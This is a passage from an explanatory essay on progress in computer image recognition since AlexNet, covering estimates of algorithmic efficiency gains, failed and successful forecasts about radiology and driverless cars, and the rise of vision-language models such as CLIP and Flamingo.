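The older methods can be tracked for longer, from 2010 to 2013. Over that period, the lowest error among entries that used only hand-designed features fell from 28.2% to 22.4%. At that average pace, such methods would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% in about 2016 if the error kept falling by the same number of percentage points each year, 2017 if it kept falling by the same proportion, and 2018 if the number of pictures per mistake kept rising by the same amount. AlexNet was therefore roughly four to six years early. This estimate is still rough because most researchers stopped working on hand-designed features after 2012, and those features might have improved faster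 with more effort.

The year 2012 was a break on any of the three scales, but the jump itself mattered less than the faster progress that followed. Hand-designed features had been reducing the error at a rate that would halve it about every nine years. Convolutional networks then halved it about every 16 months until 2015. At the old pace, the best error in 2015 would have been about 19%. It was actually 3.57%, which is 2.4 halvings lower, and less than a quarter of those halvings had been gained by 2012.

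Recognition improved quickly partly because more people were working on it. Six teams entered the ImageNet challenge in 2012, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. A larger field produces a better winner even if the average entry is no better, and tests more ideas.

### Computation needed to match AlexNet

Error can fall because researchers have better methods or because they use more computation, and the error rate alone doesn't show which. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, separated the two by holding accuracy constant. They trained well-known networks published from 2012 to 2019 with nearly the same settings, and measured how much computation each needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet. They calculated this by multiplying the computation for one pass through the training data by the number of passes.

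By 2019, a network could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation than AlexNet itself. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double their capacity every two years, would have made computation about 11 times cheaper. These are the networks that held the record at some point:

| Network | Fewer passes (factor) | Less computation per pass (factor) | Total saving |
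|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed about 8 passes instead of 90. Each pass took 2.6 times as much computation, so total computation fell by a factor of 4.3. The last four networks date from 2017 to 2019, when designers wanted networks small enough for phones.

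Two of the most successful contest designs, ResNet and VGG, are missing from the table. ResNet never held the efficiency record. An 11-layer VGG network ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it needed more computation at every level of accuracy. The contest rewarded low error regardless of how much computation a network used, so its winners show only part of the progress in efficiency. The efficiency record also leaves out much of the progress in accuracy.

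The factor of 44 depends on details of the measurement. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if Krizhevsky had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. Part of the saving came from using a network of the right size. Shrinking a 50-layer ResNet, which is larger than AlexNet's accuracy requires, cut its computation by a factor of 2.1.

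Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think that 44 understates progress, because the count starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the computation AlexNet saved over earlier methods. Estimating that saving would require working out how much computation hand-designed features would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, if they could have matched it at all.

They also credit batch normalisation, shortcuts, sparser connections and automated searches for better designs, but they did not remove each one to measure how much it contributed.

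### Sharing out the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used the published results of many networks instead of retraining them. They extended an earlier list of 124 ImageNet models and recorded each one's year, accuracy, training computation and number of training pictures. They then fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy *P*:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D)$$

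$$C = 0.889 + 0.159\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.154 \ln(\text{computation})$$

$$D = 1.783 + 0.019\,(\text{year} - 2012) + 0.063 \ln(\text{pictures})$$

Here *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, as in the gates of an LSTM. Computation and the number of pictures are measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The year stands for methods, so if a 2015 network is more accurate than a 2012 network with the same computation and data, the difference counts as better methods in the formula. Because the two parts are multiplied, adding computation or data helps little when there is too little of the other.

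For AlexNet, the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. Now take a network from 2015 with 20 times the computation and the same pictures. Its predicted accuracy is 74.3%, a gain of 13.7 points. How much of this is due to methods depends on which change we make first:

| Order | Gain from methods | Gain from computation |
|---|---|---|
| Methods first | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| Computation first | 6.4 | 7.3 |
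| Average | 7.2 | 6.5 |

The average over all possible orders is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a joint profit among partners. In this example, methods get 53% of the credit and computation gets 47%. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average.

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this to pairs of real networks. The last network in the table, ViT-e, is a vision transformer, a later design that replaces convolution with attention.

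| From | To | Methods | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet, 50 layers | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Methods thus mattered most in the early years, and computation and data mattered more later.

In the same formula, one year of better methods adds 0.159 to *C*, and doubling the computation adds 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as about one and a half doublings, so the computation needed for a given accuracy halves every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamples of their data, the average halving time was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

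That interval is very wide. If the compute needed halves every nine months, methods become 16 times more efficient over the three years from AlexNet to ResNet. They become less than three times more efficient if it halves every 25 months, and about 500 times more efficient if it halves every four months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well within the interval.

Erdil and Besiroglu think their figure is lower partly because Hernandez and Brown chose an easy target. An old network can reach a low accuracy with a bit more computation, but it may never reach a high one, however long it trains. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60%, 6.7 months for 80%, and less than a month for 88%, which only the best networks had reached. The choice of target therefore matters a lot near the highest accuracy reached, but not very much below it.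 This agrees with Hernandez and Brown's own check, which found a halving time of 17 months for the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet, almost the same as for AlexNet's.

The 65% for AlexNet to ResNet is less certain than its precision suggests. Most of the models on the list are from later years, and the formula assumes a constant rate of improvement because there was too little data to fit anything else. So the figure for 2012 to 2015 relies heavily on networks built after 2015. "Methods" also includes everything that improved with time and is not in the other two columns, such as better software and more careful tuning. Data gets no credit before 2015 because both networks used the same 1.28 million pictures, although AlexNet would not have existed without them.

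### Estimates for newer systems

Later studies have applied the same idea to language models, and most of them found faster progress. In a 2024 study summarised by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to estimate how much the score rises with computation alone, and attributed the rest of the rise over time to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computation needed falls sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no reduction to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examined how little computation developers need to match an earlier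 model, and settled on an estimate of about a 20-fold reduction for the following year.

| Estimate | Programs | Yearly reduction in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet networks | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet networks | 2.5-fold (1.4 to 8) |
| MIT CSAIL | language models | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | mostly language models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | language models | 20-fold (2 to 200) |

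These rates do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually include gains from better training data, so the name is misleading. The ImageNet figures for 2012 to 2015 are less affected by this, because everyone trained on the same pictures.

A more serious objection is that there may be no single rate to measure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from a small modern model, one at a time and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older recurrent network, but the innovations together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even with innovations from other studies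 added, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

Most of the remaining gain appeared only with more computation. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that two changes of this kind account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that the rate of progress depends on how much computation a developer has and on which older model is the baseline.

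ResNet's shortcuts are a clear example of the same effect in vision. They lowered the top-1 error by 0.06 points in an 18-layer network and by 3.5 points in a 34-layer one. A researcher with only enough computation for 18 layers would therefore have measured almost no progress in methods in 2015. The shortcuts and the additional computation share the credit for the 3.5 points, because each was worth little or nothing without the other.

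*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the result of Gundlach and colleagues but suggests another reason for it. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because computation was growing, and might have found different ones if it had stayed fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that the size of the distortion depends on how often developers measure. If they compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, at about the same scale, the distortion is small. Comparisons that span a decade, such as one between AlexNet and a vision transformer, are the most prone to it.

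AI companies have better data than outside researchers, but publish little of it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. That limit is about 200 million times the computation used to train AlexNet. His statement is good evidence that recent gains did not come from larger training runs alone, but it doesn't show how much computation and algorithms each contributed, as Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis did, and the strongest models may have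 used more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Old ingredients or new ideas

Researchers commonly explain why recognition improved when it did in one of two ways. Some say the essential ideas were decades old but needed enough labelled pictures and cheap graphics cards to work well. Others attribute the improvement mainly to new ideas. Neither Hernandez and Brown nor Erdil and Besiroglu can show which explanation is right for 2012 itself, because both studies start with AlexNet.

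There is a strong case that AlexNet's success in 2012 relied on old methods, since convolution, pooling and backpropagation were all in use by 1989. But AlexNet also needed two new things: ImageNet's large collection of labelled photographs, and graphics cards fast enough to train on them.

But data alone cannot explain why AlexNet beat the other entries of 2012, since they had the same 1.2 million pictures. Some of its methods, such as ReLUs and dropout, were also recent. In a 2022 experiment that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit network and added modern techniques, including ReLUs and dropout, without more data or computation. The error fell by more than half, so the original network could have been improved without faster computers. But a small vision transformer with the same computation did badly, so some new ideas did need more computation.

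Shapley values can't settle the argument about 2012 either. Suppose any two of the pictures, the graphics cards and the methods would have given AlexNet no advantage without the third. Whichever we add last then gets all the credit, and averaging over the six possible orders gives each a third. The result would be the same if one had taken 30 years of work and another a week. We can still say that the last ingredients to arrive were mostly the data and the hardware, along with a team willing to spend a year combining them.

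New ideas seem to explain the improvement from 2013 to 2015 better than more data or computation does. The training pictures stayed the same while the error fell from 16.4% to 3.57%. The 152-layer ResNet did need about 16 times as many multiplications per picture as AlexNet, but GoogLeNet needed only about twice as many, and its single-network error was less than half of AlexNet's.

The contest's detection task allows a more direct comparison of data and methods, because its training set grew between 2013 and 2014. The University of Amsterdam's 2013 program had an mAP of 22.6%. Trained on the larger set, with no other changes, it reached 26.3%. The team's improved 2014 program reached 32.0% on the same data. The extra data added 3.7 points, and a year of better methods added 5.7. These figures come from one team's program, but other teams' detectors also gained only a few points from additional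 data.

More computation could replace some of the new ideas, but not all. In February 2015, Microsoft's team reached an error of 4.94% without shortcuts or batch normalisation, largely by making its networks wider. But until someone thought of the shortcut, adding many more layers raised the error, however many graphics cards a laboratory had.

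## What was predicted from these results, and what had happened by 2026

On 22 October 2012, ten days after the AlexNet team presented its network in Florence, Andrej Karpathy published *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, an essay about a funny photograph of Barack Obama. The essay concluded that computers were "very, very far" from understanding the photograph. This was too pessimistic, but other people soon made forecasts that were too optimistic, some with specific dates.

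### The photograph of Obama and the scale

Pete Souza took the picture on 9 August 2010 in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas, according to Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*. Marvin Nicholson, the president's trip director, is weighing himself. Obama has put a toe on the scale behind him, and people in the background are laughing. Karpathy listed what a viewer has to work out to get the joke:

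- The picture shows a group of people indoors, and some of them are only reflections in three mirrors.
- One of them is Obama, whose face covers just a few pixels. His suit and the suits around him help.
- Another man is standing on a scale. The scale is a few white pixels on a pale background, so the viewer infers it from the man's pose.
- Obama's foot is resting lightly on the scale. This is a fact about the room in three dimensions, not about the flat picture.
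- A scale measures force, so the extra pressure makes the reading too high.
- The man on the scale can't see Obama's foot and probably can't feel the push.
- People are self-conscious about their weight, so the reading will confuse him a few seconds later.
- The people in the background expect this and find it funny.
- It is funnier because a president is doing it.

Karpathy wrote that the state of the field was "pathetic" compared with this. He doubted that more pictures, video and text with a better training method would be enough. Nobody knew how to collect data on something like how a scale works, and he thought computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world.

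The essay gives no date for its prediction, so we can't call it simply right or wrong. An earlier forecast by Karpathy is easier to check. In April 2011, he labelled 400 of CIFAR-10's tiny pictures by hand and got about 94% right, while the best program got about 80%. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, he doubted that programs would get past 85–90%. By 2015 they had reached 95%, and he added a note admitting the mistake.

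Karpathy himself co-wrote one of the leading captioning papers of 2014 with Fei-Fei Li. That didn't refute his essay, because a caption such as "a group of men in suits standing in a room" would have covered only the start of his list.

Karpathy mistook the locker room for a hallway but still got the joke. A program could likewise misidentify the room and still understand the picture, or name every object in it without getting the joke.

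### Forecasts that were already out of date

In September 2014 the web comic xkcd showed someone asking a programmer for an app that checks whether users are in a national park when they take a photo. The programmer says this will take a few hours. When asked to make the app also check whether the photo shows a bird, she answers, "I'll need a research team and five years."

PetaPixel's *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge* (2014) reported on 21 October that the photo-sharing site Flickr had a working answer within about a month. For the park, it used the location stored with the photograph. For the bird, it used a convolutional network to turn the picture into a short vector, then applied more than 1,000 yes-or-no classifiers, including one for birds. DeCAF had reused a network's features in much the same way in 2013.

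Flickr joked that the bird detector "took us less than 5 years to build", according to explain xkcd's *1425*. Flickr's team had been working on image recognition for about a year when the comic appeared. The programmer's estimate would have been sensible in 2009, but it was out of date by 2014. It was still not absurd as a measure of the total effort, because getting from the start of work on ImageNet in 2007 to Flickr's detector took seven years and several research teams.

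The comic's hidden caption describes a much worse forecast from the 1960s. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky assigned a couple of undergraduates to program a computer to identify objects through a camera, and expected them to finish in one summer. In 2024, ten years after the comic appeared, the software developer Willison called the bird problem "trivially easy" and listed several ready-made ways to solve it.

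At the end of 2015, *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015* (Mallah, 2015) predicted that the following year would bring impressive dialogue systems, high-quality video summaries and a program that dominated the game of Go. The first two predictions are too vague to score. The third came true in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used convolutional networks to judge positions on the board, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. As with the birds, what Mallah predicted already partly existed. AlphaGo had beaten a professional in October 2015, but DeepMind hadn't yet announced it when Mallah wrote.

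### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made a much stronger prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. In a longer version of the remark, given in Inside Story, he allowed that it might take ten years and compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

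Ten years later, American hospitals employed more radiologists. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employed 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The US government expected the number of radiologist jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

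Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts the forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners, so their shortage is weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks.

Hinton had made a claim about accuracy and given advice about jobs, and employment figures test only the advice. In 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) gives this view some support, describing systems that find abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation.

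The advice was still bad, because an American radiologist trains for five or six years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped training people in 2016, they would have run short of radiologists in the early 2020s, when they needed more. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

### Why better image reading did not remove the job

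Radiologists do more than read images. The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton's talk and found the argument compelling at the time. But in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, he quotes a book he later co-wrote. It lists five roles that would remain for people at least in the short and medium term: choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, interpreting the program's output, training programs on new equipment, and overruling a program, perhaps because of information it lacks. The book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles.

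Rising demand can also absorb the time that software saves. At the Mayo Clinic, one radiologist uses a tool that saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Suppose reading images takes up half of a department's hours and software cuts that part in half. The same work then takes

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75$$

of the original hours. If doctors order a third more scans, the department is back to 0.75 × 1.33 = 1, and it needs as many radiologists as before. The radiologists CNN interviewed thought that an ageing population and heavier use of imaging were increasing demand.

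A third cause is that diseases are rare, whereas the ImageNet contest tested every category equally often. Suppose 50 of 10,000 scans show a certain tumour, and a program finds 95% of the tumours and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other scans. It finds about 47 tumours but also flags about 500 scans without one, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Somebody has to weed out the false alarms and catch the tumours the program misses. Wu warns that trainees who rely on such programs too early may never learn to tell when the program is wrong.

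These obstacles are smaller in some settings. The Chinese company iKang runs more than 150 preventive medicine branches and interprets 7 to 8 million images a year. Gong, Li and Liu (2026), in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*, report that iKang needed fewer radiologists after it gave the first reading of images to AI. Check-ups produce huge numbers of similar images, and the company could separate the first reading from the rest of the work. This is one company's experience, but it is an exception to the American pattern and suggests that Hinton's forecast may hold for some parts of the profession.

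### Driverless cars and the last few errors

Driverless cars arrived later than predicted. In September 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In October 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none had done so by then. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. In 2026 it was running such services in several American cities, within areas it had chosen.

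Karpathy led the team behind the neural networks of Tesla's driver assistance system from 2017 to 2022. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he attributed the delay in self-driving cars to the work needed to make them reliable. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and a car needs many more. He said that each nine takes about as much work as the last, and that Tesla gained two or three during his five years there.

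The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell by a factor of 12.5 between 2010 and 2017, so seven years of unusually fast progress added slightly more than one nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in errors). The comparison with driving is loose, because a car gets many pictures of the same pedestrian and can combine them with data from other sensors. A forecaster who judged by the early demonstrations could easily have been right that the method worked but misjudged by years when it would be safe.

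### From captions to questions

The captioning programs of 2015 learned from a few hundred thousand sentences that people were paid to write. In January 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures and the text that appeared with them on the web.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Training gives a picture and its own text similar vectors, much as Karpathy and Li had done with regions and words. In a batch of *n* pictures and their *n* texts, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of picture *i* and text *j*. The loss for picture *i* is

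$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog with a frisbee has a similarity of 3 to its own text, 1 to a text about a cat and 0 to a text about a kitchen. The fraction is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. Training raises the photograph's similarity to its own text and lowers its similarity to the other two. A second loss compares each text with all the pictures in the same way.

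A person can then classify pictures by writing down the categories. The program compares a new photograph with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet this way, without training on any of the contest's labelled pictures.

CLIP can choose between sentences but can't write them. DeepMind's Flamingo, which Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model*, announced that April, joined an image network trained by CLIP's method to a large language model. This made it a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and answers in text. Azerbayev (2023), in *Flamingo*, a Yale lecture, explains the design:

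1. The image network turns a picture into a grid of features. Its weights stay fixed.
2. A small attention network condenses the grid, whatever its size, into a fixed number of vectors.
3. New layers inside the language model, which has 70 billion weights of its own, use attention to draw on these vectors. The language model's own weights also stay fixed.

Each new layer takes the language model's numbers *x* and the picture's vectors *v* and computes

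$$y = x + \tanh(\alpha)\, A(x, v)$$

where *A* is the result of the attention step. The learned number *α* starts at zero, and tanh(0) = 0, so at first the language model works exactly as it did without pictures. Training then lets the picture in gradually. ResNet's shortcuts rely on the same trick of starting close to "change nothing".

DeepMind trained the new parts on web pages that mixed text and pictures, 1.8 billion captioned images and videos, and another 27 million short videos. As in Google's 2014 captioning work, the goal was to make each next word more probable. But the earlier words could now include a question, which the following words answered, and captioning was the same task without a question.

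The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* describes a demonstration that Oriol Vinyals posted in 2022, in which Flamingo first mistook an old potato press for an ice crusher. After two hints, it identified the press correctly and explained how to use it. Its language model had learned about kitchen tools from text, so it did not need COCO captions about potato presses.

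This was also an answer to Karpathy's question about data. People have written a great deal about how scales work, how people feel about their weight and what presidents normally do. A model with no body can learn much of this by predicting text, so Karpathy was probably wrong about the need for bodies, at least for this photograph. He was right that getting suitable data would be a central problem.

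### The photograph again

DeepMind's Roman Ring tried Flamingo on the Obama photograph in May 2022, nine and a half years after the essay. Karpathy found the result "not exactly convincing, but cute", according to The Decoder. Some answers were wrong or imprecise, and the questions gave away much of what Flamingo had to work out. Asking where Obama's foot is, for instance, reveals that the foot matters. Still, Karpathy thought Flamingo was clearly on track to understand the joke.

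When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Karpathy, who worked there, said it had solved the picture. But he worried that his essay, or something based on it, had been in the training data. Later models have the same problem, and it is probably worse because many people have since discussed the photograph online. A 2026 model that explains the photograph perfectly may be repeating an explanation it was trained on.

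Even the item about recognising Obama no longer reliably tests a model's ability. In July 2025 the blogger minimaxir (2025) gave several models a different photograph of him and asked for names. Gemini 2.5 Flash named him, GPT-4.1 declined to, and Claude Sonnet 4 described him without naming him. The refusals probably reflect the companies' privacy rules, since such models should easily recognise a former president.

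New jokes are a better test, and results on them are mixed. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 correctly explained a meme showing someone apparently alone in a photograph supposedly taken with the wrestler John Cena, whose catchphrase is "You can't see me". To understand the joke, a program has to reason about a person who isn't in the picture.

*BanglaMemeX* (2026) tested models on memes in Bangla. One of its examples of failure shows Obama putting a medal on himself. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1 recognised Obama and the medal but misread the joke. Grok interpreted it as encouragement to work hard, although the correct labels were "funny" and "not motivational". Another meme said that even mosquitoes would die if they heard a song by Hero Alam, a Bangladeshi internet celebrity. Grok recognised that the meme was mocking the song, but interpreted it as comparing the music to the noise of mosquitoes in headphones.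 These are selected failures, so they don't show how often the models go wrong. They do suggest that recognising what a picture shows is no longer the main difficulty, and that knowledge of a particular culture can be harder for models.

### Descriptions and simple diagrams

By late 2025, people expected far more of a description than the one short sentence that COCO's judges had rated ten years earlier. TechRadar's *Testing ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in the multimodal maze* used pictures of a Times Square full of signs, Michelangelo's *Last Judgment* and a room overflowing with cables and books. The author wanted to know whether ChatGPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could describe such scenes without inventing details, the error that CHAIR measured in the older programs. One journalist's opinion of a few pictures is much weaker evidence than the human judging in the 2015 contest,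 and we can't compare the two directly.

General models did not immediately replace specialised ones on the older tasks. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* tested models of 2024 and early 2025 on object detection, classification and other standard tasks. Most of these models answer only in text, so to locate a sheep, for example, the researchers cut the picture into a grid, asked whether each piece contained one, threw away the pieces that didn't, and repeated the process on what was left. The general models did respectably on every task but fell short of the best specialised models. They were better at identifying what was in a picture than at judging depth and the angles of surfaces.

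Some pictures that are easy for people were still hard for models in 2025. The blog post *Simple for Humans, but Not for AI* describes an informal test using small diagrams made of a few coloured pixels, similar to ones the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had written about. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had trouble at first. These diagrams contain nothing to recognise except the pattern itself, so a model can't rely on what usually appears in photographs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models, and this test doesn't show whether they have the same weakness.

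Checking where a news photograph came from is more like a job than a benchmark. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots, including a version of ChatGPT that used GPT-5, ten pictures by photojournalists and asked them to do basic fact-checking. The chatbots often got it wrong, Columbia Journalism Review reported. A chatbot can describe a flooded street accurately and still give the wrong city or year, because the picture may not contain that information. A human fact-checker would look for the original photograph and contact the person who took it.
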